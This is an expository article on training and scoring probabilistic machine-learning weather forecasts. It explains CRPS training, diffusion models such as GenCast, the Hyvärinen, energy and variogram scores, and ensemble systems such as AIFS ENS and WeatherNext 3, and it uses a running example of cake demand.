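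Although the potential CRPS uses hindsight, its value for HRES was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. It was slightly better than the ensemble's score one day ahead and worse at seven and ten days. Gneiting and colleagues had expected this pattern, because an ensemble also contains information about how predictable the weather is on a particular day, which matters more at longer lead times.

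### Training on the CRPS

Developers make a network produce an ensemble by giving it random numbers along with the usual inputs. Each new draw gives a different forecast, so 50 runs give 50 members. For the cakes, one random number between 0 and 1 would be enough. A perfect network would return 6 cakes when the number is below 0.2, 8 when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and so on up the CDF.

Each training step runs the network at least twice on a past situation, using different random numbers each time, computes the CRPS of the resulting ensemble members against what happened, and adjusts the parameters to lower that score. This is enough to learn the right distribution, even though each situation has only one outcome and two members make a poor ensemble.

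To see why, let $F$ be the network's current CDF for some input and $G$ the true one, and raise a member at $x$ by a small amount $h$. Its distance from the outcome changes by $h\,[2G(x) - 1]$ on average, and its distance from the other member by $h\,[2F(x) - 1]$. The two-member fair CRPS contains half the first distance minus half the second, so its expected change is

$$h\,[G(x) - F(x)].$$

Training therefore moves a member up if the network puts too much probability at or below it, and down if it puts too little. These adjustments are zero everywhere only when $F = G$. If the distances were squared, the expected change would be $h$ times the difference between the two means, so training would correct only the mean.

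The CRPS also removes the incentive to blur. When a storm is equally likely to raise the wind by 20 knots at town A or town B, two ensemble members that both forecast a 10-knot rise at both towns have an expected CRPS of 10 at each town. If each member instead puts the full storm at one town chosen at random, the expected fair CRPS is 5.

ECMWF used this approach for AIFS-CRPS. Lang and colleagues draw separate random numbers for every point of the network's internal grid and use them to rescale the signals inside the network. In training, two or four ensemble members start from the same ERA5 state and run forward in six-hour steps. The loss is the almost fair CRPS, computed against ERA5 at each location and for each variable. Later training stages run up to 12 steps in a row.

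A similar network trained on squared error lost fine detail as the lead time grew, while the ensemble members of AIFS-CRPS show no visible blurring ten days ahead. An early version of AIFS-CRPS instead built up too much fine-scale energy, which made the contour lines on its maps wiggly. The network predicts changes and adds them to the previous state, and the researchers largely fixed the problem by smoothing that state before adding the changes.

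Lang and colleagues compared 50-member AIFS-CRPS forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better for most variables above the surface. It was often worse at about 16 km and above, where the training loss gave little weight, and the finer-grid version was worse for rain after about eight days. Its spread was too large for some variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues think this is because its members started from states that ECMWF had perturbed to suit the less accurate physics-based model.

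Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN) uses much less noise. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) feed the network 32 random numbers at each step, using the same 32 for the whole globe. This noise represents what the starting data leave undetermined. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, they train four networks separately and take a quarter of the ensemble from each. They train with two ensemble members and the fair CRPS.

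In tests on 2023 weather, with 56 ensemble members per model, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. The average improvement was 6.5%. The comparison does not isolate the training method, because FGN is also larger, with about 180 million parameters in each of its four networks, while GenCast has 57 million in total. But a cut-down FGN, with a single smaller network and no chained training, still beat GenCast on almost all combinations.

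CRPS training produces ensembles that are too narrow, because the network matches its spread to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. This problem grows with the size of the network. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) counters it in FGN's successor by switching off random parts of the network. In training, all ensemble members for the same example lose the same parts, so the network cannot use this variation to create spread. In real forecasts, each member loses different parts, which widens the ensemble.

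### Diffusion

GenCast starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines it into a weather map in many passes. It is trained with squared error, the same loss that blurred GraphCast's forecasts, but its network has a different task.

Training adds normal noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ to a real outcome $x$, which gives $z = x + \sigma\xi$. The network receives $z$, $\sigma$ and the usual inputs, and has to estimate $x$. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best estimate is the conditional mean of the outcome given all these inputs. The result about squared error therefore still holds, but the mean is now also conditional on the noisy copy.

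Consider again the customer who is equally likely to order 10 cakes or none. The table gives the conditional mean for different noisy values.

| Noisy value $z$ | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level 20 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Noise level 5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Noise level 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When $z$ contains a lot of noise, it carries almost no information about the order it came from, so the best estimate is close to 5, the average, even though no order is ever 5. When $z$ contains little noise, the original order is clear, and the best estimate is 0 or 10.

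To make a forecast, the computer draws a random $z$ at a high noise level and lowers the noise in stages. If $D$ is the network's estimate, going from noise level $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ changes $z$ to

$$D + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(z - D).$$

Suppose the first draw is 12 at noise level 20. Halving the noise five times moves it to 8.7, 7.3, 7.2, 8.5 and 9.2, and removing the rest moves it to 10. Every draw above 5 ends at 10 and every draw below 5 ends at 0, so with enough initial noise, 0 and 10 each come up about half the time. Removing all the noise in a single step would give a value close to 5. This is why diffusion needs many passes, and why its forecasts get worse when the steps are too coarse.

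The conditional means also determine the distribution mathematically. Let $p_\sigma$ be the density of the noisy values. Then

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p_\sigma(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X \mid z] - z}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a single known outcome $x$, the slope of the log density of $z$ is $(x - z)/\sigma^2$, and averaging this slope over the outcomes that could have produced $z$ gives the formula. The slopes determine the density up to a constant factor, which is fixed because the total probability must be 1. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $p_\sigma$ approaches the distribution of the outcomes. The conditional means for all noisy values at all noise levels therefore determine that distribution, although a single conditional mean would leave it mostly undetermined.

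The slopes link diffusion to a scoring rule that Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. Write $s_f(y)$ for the slope of $\log f$ at the outcome $y$. The Hyvärinen score of a forecast density $f$ is

$$s_f(y)^2 + 2\,s_f'(y).$$

If the true density is $g$, integration by parts shows that the expected extra penalty for reporting $f$ is $\mathbb{E}[(s_f(Y) - s_g(Y))^2]$, the average squared gap between the slopes of the log densities. This requires smooth densities that tend to zero at the edges. Multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so it can be used to evaluate models that give a density without its scaling factor.

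A network trained with squared error to predict $(x - z)/\sigma^2$ learns the conditional mean of that quantity, for the same reason that the mean is the best forecast under squared error. This conditional mean is the slope of $\log p_\sigma$. Apart from a constant, the network's expected loss equals the expected Hyvärinen score for the noisy outcomes. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, train a diffusion model this way, with the slope as the quantity to learn.

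The Hyvärinen score has a serious weakness on data without noise, because slopes barely depend on the relative size of two separate peaks. If the customer orders 10 cakes with a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the estimates in the table at noise level 1 stay the same to one decimal place. At noise level 20, the estimate for a noisy value of 4 rises from 4.9 to 9.0. In diffusion, the high noise levels determine how often each kind of outcome occurs, and the low ones add the detail.

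By using diffusion, GenCast became the first learned model to clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble. In the scores that Park and colleagues list for 2020, GenCast's CRPS for temperature about 1.5 km up is 27% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead, 17% lower at three days and 5% lower at ten. But diffusion makes it slow. Kossaifi and colleagues measured 140 seconds for a 12-hour GenCast step on one graphics processor, and 3.3 seconds for a six-hour step of their own CRPS-trained model.

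Park and colleagues combine CRPS training with diffusion training. CRPS training gives the network no information about the future, which corresponds to diffusion at its highest noise level, where the noisy copy is pure noise. They found that CRPS training began to overfit when the network had to forecast three or five days ahead in a single step, with scores on new data getting worse while the training loss kept falling. They therefore trained the network on partly noisy copies of the future as well, still scoring it with the CRPS. For FGN's design, this lowered the CRPS by 9.4% at three days but only 0.8% at 12 hours. The trained network still needs just one pass per step.

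### How places vary together

A CRPS computed place by place checks each place's distribution but not how the places vary together. Suppose a storm will bring 20 knots to exactly one of two towns, and three forecasters each give each town an even chance. The first says exactly one town will be hit, the second treats the towns as independent, and the third expects the storm to hit both or neither. All three get the same CRPS.

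| | Exactly one town | Independent towns | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that both are hit | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| CRPS, summed over the towns | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CRPS of the higher of the two winds | 0 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Energy score | 7.1 | 8.5 | 12.9 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 100 | 400 |

All three forecasters get the same place-by-place CRPS whichever town is hit, but the differences between their forecasts would matter a great deal to a rescue service with one crew for both towns. Scoring a combined quantity, such as the higher of the two wind speeds, distinguishes the forecasters, but only on that quantity.

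The energy score extends the CRPS to several places at once. It is $\mathbb{E}\|X - y\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X - X'\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the straight-line distance between two maps, with each place as one coordinate. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, but it can be very insensitive to errors in the dependence between places. Suppose the winds at two towns each follow N(0,1) with a correlation of 0.8. A forecast that treats them as independent raises the expected energy score by only 3%. With 100 such pairs, independent of one another, the increase is 0.04%. Over many places, the distance between two maps depends mainly on the typical size of the difference at each place, and hardly at all on which places differ together.

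The variogram score compares the observed difference between two places with the average difference in the forecast:

$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl(|y_i - y_j| - \mathbb{E}|X_i - X_j|\bigr)^2.$$

This score is very sensitive to dependence, as the table shows, but it is not strictly proper. Adding 50 knots to the forecast at every town leaves it unchanged, and a forecaster who is certain that the storm will hit A gets a perfect 0 even when it hits B. It is therefore useful only alongside a score for each town.

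FGN addresses the problem through its design rather than its loss. Each six-hour step produces about 87 million numbers, but for a given starting state they can vary only through 32 random numbers shared by all places. This makes it hard for the network to vary each town independently. It doesn't determine which towns vary together, since a single shared number could send the storm to exactly one of A and B, or to both or neither, with the same CRPS. Alet and colleagues speculate that capturing the real dependence is the easiest way for such a constrained network to do well everywhere at once, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees it.

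Tests by Alet and colleagues suggest that this mostly works. When they averaged the forecasts over areas from 120 km to 3,828 km across, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's on average, although GenCast learns from whole maps and FGN only from separate places. FGN was also 4.8% better for wind speeds, which depend on two wind components together. However, some of its humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal grid. They suspect that the 32 random numbers FGN draws may be slightly too few.

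Other groups change the loss. Kossaifi and colleagues split each map into waves, as in the analysis of GraphCast's blur, and add the CRPS of each wave's strength to the loss. They include this term because networks trained only place by place tend to produce maps with too little fine-scale energy, and they report that it lets them use thousands of random numbers without FGN's restriction. The term doesn't depend on where each wave's crests lie, so it measures how rough a map is but not whether its features are in the right places.

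In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, Choi and Hong (2026) run the forecasts of their model, Astra, through a frozen copy of the same network and apply the CRPS to the signals inside it. Each signal combines several variables and neighbouring places, so its CRPS also depends on how their values vary together. In a small version of the network, this lowered the ordinary CRPS by 3.0% for the same training time.

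### Forecasting systems in 2026

ECMWF put AIFS ENS, its operational version of AIFS-CRPS, into service on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It issues 51 forecasts alongside the physics-based ensemble. According to ECMWF, the second version, in operation since 12 May 2026, replaced the almost fair CRPS with a multi-scale loss, which scores the ensemble at several spatial scales.

In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report fewer artefacts and more realistic structures across scales, although ECMWF changed other parts of the network at the same time. They also note that these models depend on the physics-based system that supplies their starting states. When ECMWF upgraded that system, the old AIFS's errors in forecasting surface temperature rose by up to 20% until the researchers retrained it on the new data.

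Google runs WeatherNext 3, which produces 64 ensemble members for the next 15 days and starts a new forecast every hour, with surface variables on a grid of about 10 km. Google still trains it on a CRPS computed separately at each place. Google reports that its CRPS for rain is up to 50% lower than that of physics-based forecasts. The comparison uses a satellite-based rain estimate that WeatherNext 3 was also trained to predict, which gives it an advantage over models that were not.

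High-quality ensembles also now require less computation. In tests on 2020 weather, Astra and GenCast both had an average CRPS 7.1% lower than ECMWF's ensemble, but Astra took only 9.8% as much computation to train as GenCast. It produces 50 forecasts of 15 days each in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Whether diffusion or CRPS training gives better forecasts is unsettled. ECMWF found AIFS-CRPS more accurate than diffusion models in its tests. Kossaifi and colleagues trained the same basic network in three ways and compared each version with GenCast on 28 starting dates in 2020. Their diffusion version was about as good as GenCast, except on one measure of the large-scale flow. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better around days eight to ten. The best results came from stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion that turns the current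 weather, instead of pure noise, into the next state in small random steps. This version beat GenCast for about the first week.

### Outside weather

The same methods are also used for other kinds of forecasting. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) uses simulated physical systems to compare an eight-member network trained on the almost fair CRPS with a relative of diffusion that takes 50 steps per forecast. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) applies CRPS training to a method that describes a changing system as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own rate of growth, decay or oscillation. Its loss averages the CRPS over the parts of the system, so it also does not determine how the parts vary together.

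Retailers usually need to know how demand on different days varies together. Suppose the baker restocks once a week and has a perfect predictive distribution for each of the next seven days, with a 10% chance each day of demand for 24 cakes. If the days are independent, the chance of selling 168 cakes in the week is one in ten million. If the office places its bulk order either every day or not at all, the chance is 10%. Every daily score is the same in both cases. Most of the time-series foundation models in the 2025 survey issued either point forecasts or a separate distribution for each step, so their forecasts could not show which case applied.

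Dependence over time is easier to learn than dependence between places, because the days come in order. A model can forecast Monday, draw one value from that distribution, forecast Tuesday given the drawn value, and continue to Sunday. Repeating this many times gives an ensemble of whole weeks, and adding up each week gives a distribution for the total. DeepAR, the neural network that did well on the technicians' marketplace, works this way. It trains on the log score, which suits the method. The probability of a whole week is the product of each day's probability given the days before it, so the daily log scores add up to the log score of the week. A model that minimises their expected sum has therefore learned the joint distribution of all seven days. GenCast and FGN use the same procedure to step their forecasts forward in time.
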